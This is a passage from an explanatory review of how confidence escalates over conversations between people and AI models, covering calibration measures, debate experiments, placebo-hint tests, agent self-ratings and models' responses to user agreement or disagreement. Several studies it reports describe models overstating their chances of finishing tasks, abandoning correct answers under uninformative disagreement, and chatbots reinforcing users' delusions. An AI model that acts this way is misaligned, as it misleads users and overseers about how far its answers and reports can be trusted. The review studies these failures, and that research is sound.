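# How Confidence Builds Up Between People and AI Models over a Conversation

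## What it means for confidence to escalate in a conversation

Confidence escalation is a rise in certainty during a conversation without a matching increase in evidence or accuracy. Two people can make each other more certain in this way, and so can a person and an AI model, which here means a large language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so the user's opinions and the model's own earlier answers both influence its next reply. After reading that reply, the user may be more or less sure than before.

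In an invented example, a driver hears a rattle under her car and writes to a model that it might be the heat shield, a thin plate near the exhaust that she knows can work loose. The model replies that this is quite likely. She says that makes sense and she is now fairly sure. The model answers that everything she describes points to the heat shield. She then says it is definitely the heat shield and asks where to order one. Each message is a turn, so this exchange has five turns; a round is one message from each party. If asked at each turn how likely the heat shield was to be the cause, the driver might have said 60%, 80% and 95%, and the model 70% and 90%, even though nobody had looked under the car.

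She may still be right. Whether 95% is too high depends on how often similar hunches with similar evidence turn out to be true.

### Confidence, calibration and log-odds

Confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns to an answer or claim being right. Expressed confidence is what they convey to the other party, either as a number or in words such as "certainly" or "might". Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, about 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence are true. Measuring calibration requires many claims, grouped by confidence, because any single claim is either true or false.

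The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of answers overall. With 100 invented answers in three bins, the sum looks like this:

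| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 0.0 |
| **ECE** | 100 | 73 | | | **10.5 points** |

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that got the same 73 answers right could state 73% every time and have an ECE of zero. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found something close to this in small open models of the Qwen2.5 family. On 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right, verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for a measure based on agreement among repeated answers. Verbal confidence had the lower ECE because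 its scores clustered near the overall success rate, but agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well. Researchers call this ability discrimination, and often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed gap at each turn, confidence minus accuracy, is more useful for detecting escalation.

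Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), are a better scale than percentages for adding up evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add together in log-odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 95% has 2.94 (in natural logarithms). The driver's rise from 60% to 95% is a gain of about 2.5. To justify it, she would need evidence nearly thirteen times as likely to turn up if the shield is loose as if it is not. The last few percentage points require more evidence than their size suggests, since going from 95% to 99% takes more than going from 50% to 80%.

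### Warranted and unwarranted rises

Many rises in confidence are justified. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 50% chance that the shield is loose, and a friend looks under the car. The friend's quick verdicts are right 80% of the time, whether or not the shield is loose. The driver's probability should rise to 80% if the friend says the shield is loose and fall to 20% if the friend says it isn't. Before the friend speaks, the two verdicts are equally likely, so her average probability afterward is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, the same as where she started.

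In general, a calibrated agent's expected change in the probability of a fixed claim is zero, whatever probability she starts from. If she could foresee that she would be surer tomorrow, she would already have grounds to be surer today. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If she is at 80% after hearing from the first friend, a second friend who is also right 80% of the time will agree with the first 68% of the time, which takes her to 94%, and disagree 32% of the time, which takes her back to 50%. The weighted average of those two outcomes is still 80%.

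Confidence in the current best answer, by contrast, can rise predictably. Before anyone looks, "loose" and "not loose" each have a probability of 50%. After one verdict, the more likely answer has a probability of 80%. This 30-point rise was certain to happen, and it is justified because accuracy also rises from 50% to 80%. With three independent friends, average confidence in the best answer and accuracy both reach 89.6%.

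Now suppose there is only one friend, who gives the same verdict three times, and the driver treats each one as independent evidence. Each verdict adds 1.39 to her log-odds, so her confidence rises from 80% to 94% to 98.5%. This rise counts as escalation because her accuracy stays at 80%.

The test has two parts. The average probability given to a claim fixed in advance should not move in a predictable direction over many conversations, and confidence in whichever answer is leading should rise only as much as accuracy does. A single transcript cannot fail either part, because it may contain a lucky or unlucky run of evidence.

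The test can mislead experimenters who use only true claims. A calibrated agent's confidence in those claims should rise on average (in the example above, from 50% to 68% after one verdict), because evidence tends to support true claims. Thinking also complicates what counts as "new evidence". A model that works through a long sum may become more accurate without learning any outside fact, so experimenters need to check whether its accuracy rose to tell whether a rise in its confidence is warranted.

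*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models depart from the zero-expected-change property. He and colleagues had a second model identify the belief expressed at successive points in a model's reasoning, then regressed each change in belief on the belief held before it. Rational updating predicts a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Across six models, three kinds of question and three system prompts, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups where a model reasoned step by step on its own. The average slope ranged from 0.037 on forecasting questions to 0.103 on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. A slope of 0.1 means that two beliefs 50 points apart end up 5 points further apart after one step. On forecasting questions,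 where the outcomes later became known, steeper slopes were associated with worse predictions.

These runs had no user, and the models (GPT-4o and its contemporaries) are now old. The slope also measures only part of the property. If every claim gained five points whatever its starting level, the slope would be zero but the beliefs would still drift predictably, so the average change matters too. The measurement is also sensitive to noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents and warns that noisy readings of belief can make a perfectly rational agent look as if it over-reacts. A reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope below zero. This bias is in the opposite direction from the entrenchment result, so random noise of this kind probably does not explain it.

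### Reading confidence from a model and from a person

All of this presupposes that one can find out how confident a party is. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, divide the methods for models into explicit ones, where the model puts its certainty into text, and implicit ones, where the researcher infers it. There are four in common use:

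- **Stated number.** The researcher asks for a percentage along with the answer.
- **Wording.** The researcher maps phrases such as "I think" or "almost certainly" onto probabilities, usually with the help of human ratings.
- **Token probability.** A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question one takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescales them to sum to one, and reads off the largest.
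- **Agreement among repeated samples.** One asks the same question ten times, say, and if seven replies give B, confidence in B is 70%.

A user in an ordinary chat normally sees only the wording, and a number if they ask for one.

These readings do not agree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared all four on 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probability was best calibrated, followed by agreement, wording and stated numbers. When the questions had no answer options, though, wording did better than token probability (an expected calibration error of 0.490 against 0.537, both very poor), because the average probability of the words in a free answer depends more on fluent phrasing than on truth. Earlier comparisons also contradict each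 other, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes this partly to the measuring protocol. Even for identical answers, which signal looks better can change with how the comparison is run. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that hardly anyone has studied the effect of this choice systematically. Studies of conversations therefore need to use the same reading from the first turn to the last, and cannot assume that a rise in one signal means a rise in the others.

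Another problem with stated numbers is that models use very few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of items and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those items. A model that starts at 100 cannot give a higher number later, even if its wording becomes more confident, and a move from 90 to 95 may only be a switch between two numbers the model uses often.

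Ghosh and colleagues tested the stability of verbal reports directly, again on small Qwen2.5 models. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. If the three formats measured the same underlying certainty, they would rank the questions in much the same order, but the rank correlations were between −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the items for which they had stated 90 or higher. Larger models may well do better, but a stated number needs some support from behaviour before we treat it as a belief.

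Researchers measure people's confidence mostly through ratings and wording. A rating is the answer to a question such as "how sure are you, from 0 to 100?", and these answers also tend to be round numbers. Steyvers and Peters cite work in which humans and models doing the same tasks were both overconfident, and about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Wording is an even looser guide to confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also took it to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more serious, such as deafness rather than insomnia. And people hedge for reasons other than doubt, such as being polite to a boss. So a user who has stopped saying "maybe" by the fifth turn may have become more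 certain, or may just have relaxed.

The confidence a hedge conveys also depends on the reader's language. Terranova and colleagues had up to ten native speakers per language mark the range of confidence that each of 80 hedged answers conveyed. The average range in English was about 23 points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest expressions as more confident than others did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest as less confident. The groups are too small to put much weight on the exact differences, but a single chart matching words to percentages clearly won't work for everyone.

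### How consistently models use hedging words

Readers could still understand a model that used "perhaps" in an unusual way if it used the word consistently. Two studies have looked for this consistency.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often seven models were right when they used a given phrase, such as "fairly certain", across seven question sets. The phrases were fairly consistent within a question set, where a phrase's accuracy in one half of the data predicted its accuracy in the other half with an average calibration error of 8 points. When accuracies from one question set were used to predict those in another, the error grew to 18 points, slightly worse than for the models' stated numbers. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. The phrases' accuracies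 were also bunched together, and only 4 of 49 combinations of model and question set had a reasonably common phrase with an accuracy below 10%.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated the earlier study with 13 newer models and 11 question sets, but replaced accuracy with the model's own confidence, measured by agreement among repeated samples. They also found that the confidence associated with each phrase was fairly steady within a task but shifted between tasks, and that the phrases covered a narrow range of confidence. Much of the apparent disagreement with the earlier study on ordering, where most models had rank correlations of 0.68 or more, came from counting the absence of any hedge as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged answers, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash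 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for a few models.

Social setting also seems to affect how models express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen before a monarch. Whether the models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers or not at all changed with the role, and so did their calibration. This complicates the study of long conversations, in which the tone between user and model tends to change.

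On this evidence, the most trustworthy sign of escalating confidence in a transcript is probably the complete disappearance of hedges. Readers can learn a little from a change from "might" to "probably" on the same topic, but almost nothing from comparing the "probably" in a question about tax with the "probably" in a question about car repair. Even the first two judgments are extrapolations, because both studies of hedging phrases used separate questions and did not follow phrases through a single conversation.

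### The four influence paths

Certainty can rise over a conversation through four influence paths, which are the routes by which earlier messages affect later ones. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes these paths in a study of chat logs from people who had developed delusions while using chatbots, but they apply to ordinary confidence too.

| Path | Name in Mehta and colleagues | In the heat-shield exchange |
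|---|---|---|
| Model to user | Belief reinforcement | "Quite likely" makes the driver surer |
| User to model | Belief mirroring | Her "fairly sure" draws a firmer reply |
| Model to itself | Self-consistency maintenance | Its first "quite likely" makes agreement more probable in its next reply |
| User to self | Belief entrenchment | Having written "fairly sure", she finds it harder to go back to "might" |

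A loop between the user and the model needs both cross-party paths, model to user and user to model. If only the user affects the model, the driver talks herself into certainty while the model echoes her, and she would have reached 95% by writing in a notebook instead. If only the model affects the user, it persuades her, but her growing certainty doesn't change its next reply. When both paths exist, a rise in one party's confidence can raise the other's, which can then raise the first party's further. The paths from each party to itself can prolong a rise but can't pass it to the other party.

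All of these cases can produce the same five messages. Mehta and colleagues estimated all four paths to be above zero in their logs, but these estimates rely on the order of the messages, and an unmeasured cause could be affecting both parties. The cleaner way to establish a cross-party path is to deliberately change one party's messages and measure how the other's confidence changes.

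## How a model's confidence changes as its own conversation grows longer

The path from the model to itself is the easiest of the four to study, because an experimenter can keep the user's messages neutral, or replace the user with another model, and measure the model's confidence as its own words accumulate in the transcript. If those words alone made a model more confident, its confidence would rise in every long chat, even if the user never expressed an opinion.

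Experiments on how models' confidence changes during a conversation have had mixed results. Confidence rose by about ten points over three rounds when models argued one side of a debate, but barely changed or fell when they answered neutral follow-up questions. When models received clues one at a time, the result depended on how researchers measured their confidence.

### Debates with private bets

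*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 policy debates among ten models. In each debate, one model argued for a motion and the other against it over three rounds. After each round, each model privately bet on its own chance of winning, on a scale from 0 to 100. Models also debated identical copies of themselves, and in one version they first read that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

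| Opponent | First bet | Last bet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.4 points |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 points |
| An identical copy, with the odds given as even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 points |

A debate suits the zero-expected-change test well, because "I will win" is a claim fixed in advance. Since each debate has one winner, calibrated bets must average 50% in every round. A model may have good reason to bet above 50% if it is better than most of its opponents, but then their bets should be below 50% by the same amount. A model debating an identical copy of itself has no reason to think it is the better debater.

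In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more, which Prasad and Nguyen call a logical impossibility. That claim is too strong for any single debate, because neither side had seen the other's latest speech when it bet. Suppose each speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong speech always beats a weak one, and a coin flip decides ties. A debater who knows only that her own speech was strong should put her chance of winning at 75%. In a quarter of debates both speeches are strong, so both debaters put their chances at 75%, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

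Both sides still bet 75% or more on winning far too often for calibrated debaters. If debaters are calibrated, at least three in four of their bets of 75% or more must come true. Since 100 debates produce only 100 wins, they can make at most 133 such bets and lose at most 33 of them. Each debate in which both sides bet that high contains one of these losing bets, so on average this can happen in at most a third of debates. It happened almost twice as often among Prasad and Nguyen's models.

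Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, did not become more confident in debates against other models. Much of the rise in the even-odds debates came from two models whose initial confidence was below 50%, so part of it may be those models returning to the figure in their instructions. When a prompt told the models to look for weaknesses in their own case, the rise shrank to 3 points.

These debates don't isolate the model's influence on itself, because the opponent's speeches enter the transcript too. But those speeches argue the other way, and over many debates between identical copies the two sets of arguments should cancel out. The models apparently gave more weight to their own. This may partly be choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already picked it. The bets may also be part of the role, with the model betting as a keen debater would.

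Prasad and Nguyen ran these debates between February and May 2025, and the ten models are now several generations old. No one appears to have repeated the bets with current models. The nearest newer evidence is *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), in which two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect. These questions had correct answers, and either model could change its answer. A model that switched to its opponent's answer usually became considerably more confident. A model that kept its own answer did not become less confident, even after reading the case against it. However, Vamosi and Forkert instructed both models to be confident, and neither ever reported confidence below 60%. Some of the gain may also be warranted, since an answer that survives an argument could well be right more often.

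### Neutral follow-up questions

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested models without an opponent or an assigned side. Self-anchoring means a model treats its own earlier answers as grounds for its later ones. Harshavardhan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a question, then made four requests to elaborate, such as "Can you explain your reasoning step by step?" The requests contained no new facts or opinions. In a control condition, the models answered the same question five times in separate chats. Harshavardhan predicted that confidence would rise over the five-turn conversations.

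The prediction failed. The table shows the average change in stated confidence from the first turn to the fifth, in percentage points.

| Model | Factual questions | Technical questions | Open-ended questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

These numbers come from very small samples. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions, but only 15 per model went through the five-turn conversation, five of each kind. Claude's decline comes almost entirely from five open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to about 78%. The decline is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.029), but not after a correction for testing three models.

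Confidence also had little room to rise on factual and technical questions, where it started between 98% and 100%, so two-thirds of the questions could hardly have shown the predicted effect. Given Dai and Wang's results, this ceiling is unsurprising. The zeros in the table mean that the models did not become less sure of their factual answers, but we can't infer from them what would happen to confidence that starts at 60%.

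The paper also reports large changes in expected calibration error, but these may not reflect real changes in calibration. In the control condition, Gemini's error fell from 0.327 on the first asking to 0.005 on the second. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that self-anchoring suppresses. But every asking took place in a new chat, so the model could not have learned from the previous one, and the two figures should differ only by chance. In the five-turn conversations, GPT-5.2's error went from 0.355 to 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and finally 0.629, while its average confidence ended less than a point from where it began. If confidence barely moves, such large changes in error must come mostly from the accuracy scores. The largest changes involved open-ended questions, which Harshavardhan defines as having no single correct answer, so it isn't clear what those scores measure.

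The confidence figures also have a problem. Harshavardhan obtained them by asking, "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?" According to the protocol, each conversation included this question once, at a random point, but the results compare the first turn with the fifth.

That question isn't entirely neutral either, because it invites the model to name its weakest point. A request to add anything important does something similar. Elaborating on an open-ended question tends to bring up exceptions and rival views, and a model that has just listed them has some reason to be less sure. In a debate, by contrast, each of the model's turns adds more arguments for the same side. This difference could explain why the two studies found opposite results, though they also used different models, and one asked about the chance of winning a debate while the other asked about the chance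 that an answer is right.

### Measuring confidence as information accumulates

Later turns in a real conversation often add information, and confidence should then rise along with accuracy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, built conversations of this kind from two guessing games. One model knew a secret city or object and gave hints one at a time until a second model named it and judged that no other answer fitted. In one city game, the first four hints were that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the answer was Bogor in Indonesia.

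Zhang and colleagues kept only the successful games, 223 with cities and 226 with objects. They showed the fixed transcripts to four open models, two from Llama 3.1 and two from Qwen2.5, and recorded each model's guess and confidence at every turn. They also used two existing sets of quiz questions in which the clues get easier.

Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence. Zhang and colleagues introduced InfoECE, which groups them by how far the conversation has progressed. Turn i of a conversation with L turns has an information level of i/L, so turn 2 of 4 and turn 5 of 10 both count as halfway. One sorts all turns into B bins by this level and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

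InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |acc(b) − conf(b)|

If guesses made about halfway through the conversation are right 20% of the time and the model's average confidence in them is 80%, that bin contributes a gap of 60 percentage points. Every bin has the same weight, unlike in ordinary expected calibration error (ECE).

InfoECE is useful for studying escalation because it compares average confidence with accuracy at each stage of the conversation. Like ordinary ECE, it does not measure whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones.

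A second measure, Kendall's tau, tracks how consistently confidence rises over a conversation. It is the number of pairs of turns in which the later turn has higher confidence, minus the number in which it has lower confidence, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means confidence rose at every turn, and 0 means there was no overall trend. A good confidence signal should have a high tau here because every retained game moves toward a solution, but a high tau would be a warning sign in a conversation without new information.

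The models' stated confidence scored poorly on these measures. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B guessed correctly 18.6% of the time, and its stated confidence had an InfoECE of 65.5 points and a tau of only 0.17. So its confidence was much too high from the start and tracked the growing evidence only weakly.

Zhang and colleagues got better results from a method they call P(Sufficient). It adapts an older method, P(True), in which the researcher shows a model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability that the model assigns to the token for "true". For P(Sufficient), the researcher instead asks whether the information so far is enough to conclude that the answer is exactly this one. After the four hints above, "Bogor" might be right, but many other cities also fit, so P(Sufficient) should be low even if the guess is correct.

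With P(Sufficient), Llama 3.1 70B had an InfoECE of 5.3 points and a tau of 0.82 in the city game. The method had little advantage over stated confidence for Qwen2.5 72B in the object game, where InfoECE was 45.9 points with P(Sufficient) and 47.9 with stated confidence.

P(Sufficient) estimates whether the clues so far are enough to settle the answer, which is different from the probability that the answer is right. It works as a stand-in for that probability when each clue rules out candidates, because the model's accuracy and the sufficiency of the clues then grow together. A doctor who is 90% sure of a diagnosis could correctly say that the evidence is not sufficient, since one in ten such patients has something else.

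### The placebo-hint test

Confidence could rise in these games because of the evidence or just because there are more turns. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues took a conversation just before a hint and continued it in two ways, once with the real hint and once with a placebo. The placebo was a question and answer that added length but no useful information, such as confirming that the city contains buildings or that the object can be thought about. If confidence depends on the evidence, it should change after the real hint but not after the placebo.

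The table gives some of the average confidence levels from the city game, in percent.

| Model and method | Before | After placebo | After real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, number stated after reasoning | 78.4 | 78.8 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(Sufficient) | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, P(True) | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

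The first row is close to the ideal result. In the third, the placebo, an empty turn, raised confidence more than a real hint did, which is a clear case of confidence rising with the number of turns alone. Such cases were uncommon. Across four models, five methods and two games, confidence fell after the placebo in 26 of the 40 comparisons. Stated numbers never rose by more than 3.4 points. The main exception was P(True) in the city game, which rose by an average of 5.6 points, mostly because of the two models in the table. Of the 40 placebo changes, 18 were statistically significant rises or falls, compared with 27 of the changes after real hints.

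A placebo is not evidence for or against an answer, so it should leave confidence unchanged. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count it in favour of P(Sufficient) that it often drops after a placebo, because this shows that it does not rise simply because the conversation gets longer. The drop from 14.3% to 3.0% is a change of about 1.7 in log-odds, which is more than the driver with the rattling car should allow for a friend's verdict that is right 80% of the time. With Qwen2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) fell about as much after a real hint as after a placebo, so in that case it did not distinguish evidence from filler.

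The form of a conversation can affect confidence even when the information stays the same. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a short summary of the hints so far in a single message. Accuracy usually changed by only a point or two. But Llama 3.1 70B's P(Sufficient) fell from 34.8% to 15.3% in the object game, while its stated confidence rose from 80.6% to 87.7% in the city game. The models were not reliably more confident after a long conversation than after a short one with the same content.

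### One conversation, four readings

These results depend so much on the method used that the methods may not be measuring the same thing. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this by applying four of them to the same transcripts. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions. A second message, which contained no information about the answer, then asked it to answer again briefly and to keep its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.0%.

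| Reading | Average change after the repeat request |
|---|---|
| Stated number | −10 points |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | +14 points |
| P(True) | +0.7 points |
| Probe on the model's internal activations | +15 points |

A researcher who used only one of these readings could have reported a fall, a rise or no change from the same conversations. The token probabilities are the easiest to explain, because the first answer is already in the transcript and its words are easier to predict when the model repeats it. The model's own words do cause this effect, but it concerns the wording of the answer more than its truth.

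The probe is a simple classifier that Tran trained on the model's internal activations during first answers to predict whether an answer was right, then left unchanged for the second turn. On questions outside its training set, the probe's score rose by 32 points for wrong answers that stayed wrong, which should not happen if it measured truth. Tran concludes that in this model the probe follows whichever answer the model keeps. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller effect of the same kind, but the effect did not hold up in four other models.

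The change in stated confidence also varied by model. It fell consistently only in Qwen2.5-7B, where it had started far below the model's accuracy, and it rose in Microsoft's Phi-4. In tests on four other models, token probability rose in three of them after the repeat request, and P(True) moved by less than 3 points.

Of 81 wrong answers that survived one repeat request, only three had become right by the tenth turn. Starting a fresh chat didn't correct any of them either, but that tells us little about whether the repeated answers in the transcript kept the model from correcting itself. Tran had the model always choose its most probable next token, so a fresh chat with the same question would nearly always produce the same answer again.

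### Agents that rate their own progress

The longest transcripts come from agents, models that carry out a task in many steps by running programs, opening files or searching the web. Most of an agent's transcript is its own actions and their results. "I will complete this task" is also a fixed claim, so a calibrated agent's average confidence in it should not drift.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for their chance of success after every step of a software task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. By contrast, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence fell during harder software tasks. They had a second instance of the same model read the agent's work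 when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Between the first and last readings, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. The true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27% respectively.

In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents rated their own chances during long tasks. Their average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, while their actual success rate was 31%. This drop doesn't fit the explanation that an agent inflates its own chances while an outside reader does not. The wording of the request may matter more than who does the rating. Kaddour and colleagues told the second instance to look for signs of confusion in the unfinished work, and any long attempt at a hard problem will contain some.

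The falling confidence in their study was also nearly the same for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so it gave almost no information about which attempts had worked. When another instance reviewed the finished work, average confidence was high again, at 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered these figures. But GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence dropped by 11 points for working solutions and 12 points for broken ones, so the instruction made the model more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. The self-critical prompt in Prasad and Nguyen's debates may have had the same effect.

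### Which conditions produce a rise

A model's confidence rose most consistently when it was assigned to argue for one position, even against an identical copy of itself. Length alone does not seem to be enough to raise confidence, because neutral follow-ups and placebo hints had small or mixed effects. The content of the extra turns probably matters more than their number. Arguing for an answer adds only reasons to believe it, whereas elaborating or looking for problems also brings up reasons to doubt it.

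Confidence also has almost no room to rise on factual questions where it starts at 98%. It can move in either direction on open-ended questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less sure of its answers and GPT-5.2 became slightly surer. How confidence is measured can create or hide a rise, because token probability tends to go up when a model repeats itself, regardless of how the model's stated confidence changes.

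These conclusions come from comparing studies that differ in their models, their questions and the claims the models rated. A direct test would give the same model the same questions, with and without a side to defend, and measure its confidence the same way at every turn. Until someone runs that test, the idea that having an assigned side affects how a model's confidence changes is a well-supported guess.

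An ordinary chat falls between these designs. Nobody assigns the model a side, but it can end up defending its first answer as if it were one. Mehta and colleagues found signs of this in real chat logs, where a model's earlier messages made similar ones more likely later. If the driver asks why the heat shield is the most likely cause of her rattle, the model's next turn will resemble a debate speech. If she asks what else could cause it, the model has a reason to list alternatives, and its confidence may well fall.

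## How the user's messages change the model's confidence

A user can agree with a model, object, or offer her own answer, and she can sound more or less sure. A model should give some weight to both what she says and how sure she sounds. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence), treats a user's stated belief as evidence. A model that moves toward the user's view is therefore not always being sycophantic. For example, a driver who says what is making her car rattle may have had the same noise fixed before. To tell whether a model has moved too far, one needs to know how far the user's message should have moved it.

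In studies that compared how much models changed their confidence with how much they should have, the models overreacted to users' disagreement and responded to agreement about as much as they should. How sure users said they were made surprisingly little difference.

### A first answer, then advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, built an experiment in which the correct change in confidence is known. They asked a model which of two numbers was a city's latitude, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and read its confidence from the token probabilities of "a" and "b". They then sent a second prompt, in which they varied three things:

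- **The first answer.** The transcript showed the model's own first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- **The advice.** The prompt reported that another model had picked the same answer or the opposite one, or it blanked out the other model's answer.
- **The adviser's accuracy.** The prompt put this at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%.

The model then chose again, and the researchers measured its new confidence in its original choice, even if it had switched. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answers and accuracy. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. Hiding the first answer wouldn't work with people, who remember what they chose.

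Because the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule fixes the right response. If the model has confidence p in its answer and the adviser is right with probability a, then:

- after agreement, new log-odds = log-odds(p) + log-odds(a)
- after disagreement, new log-odds = log-odds(p) − log-odds(a)

Suppose a model is 80% sure and an adviser is right 70% of the time. The model's confidence should rise to 90% if the adviser agrees and fall to 63% if the adviser disagrees. The two changes are equal in log-odds, but the fall is 17 percentage points and the rise only 10. So even an ideal reasoner who starts fairly confident will lose more percentage points from disagreement than they gain from agreement.

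Gemma's asymmetry was much larger. When its first answer was hidden, agreement moved its confidence 1.1 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, and disagreement moved it 2.6 times as far. In the example, a fall 2.6 times the correct size takes the model from 80% to about 37%, so it now prefers the other answer. The ratios were similar for GPT-4o (1.1 and 2.4) and larger for Gemma 3 27B (1.3 and 3.4).

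With two options, an ideal reasoner abandons her answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right than she is. The table compares that rule with the confidence below which Gemma 3 12B switched answers more than half the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question does no better than chance, so its disagreement contains no information. Gemma still usually switched to such an adviser's answer when it was less than 77% confident in its own. Above that threshold, its tendency to switch dropped sharply.

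Showing the model its first answer instead raised its confidence in that answer, by an average of 21 percentage points in Gemma 3 12B, 20 in Gemma 3 27B and 14 in GPT-4o, although that answer contained no new information. When given opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B switched answers 85% of the time with its first answer hidden and 39% with it visible. This choice-supportive bias may also have raised the bets in Prasad and Nguyen's debates.

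Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the answer it saw. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it was still using the question. When they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, its bias toward keeping a visible answer disappeared. It switched 31% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33% when it was visible. Whose answer it is seems to matter to other models' confidence too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

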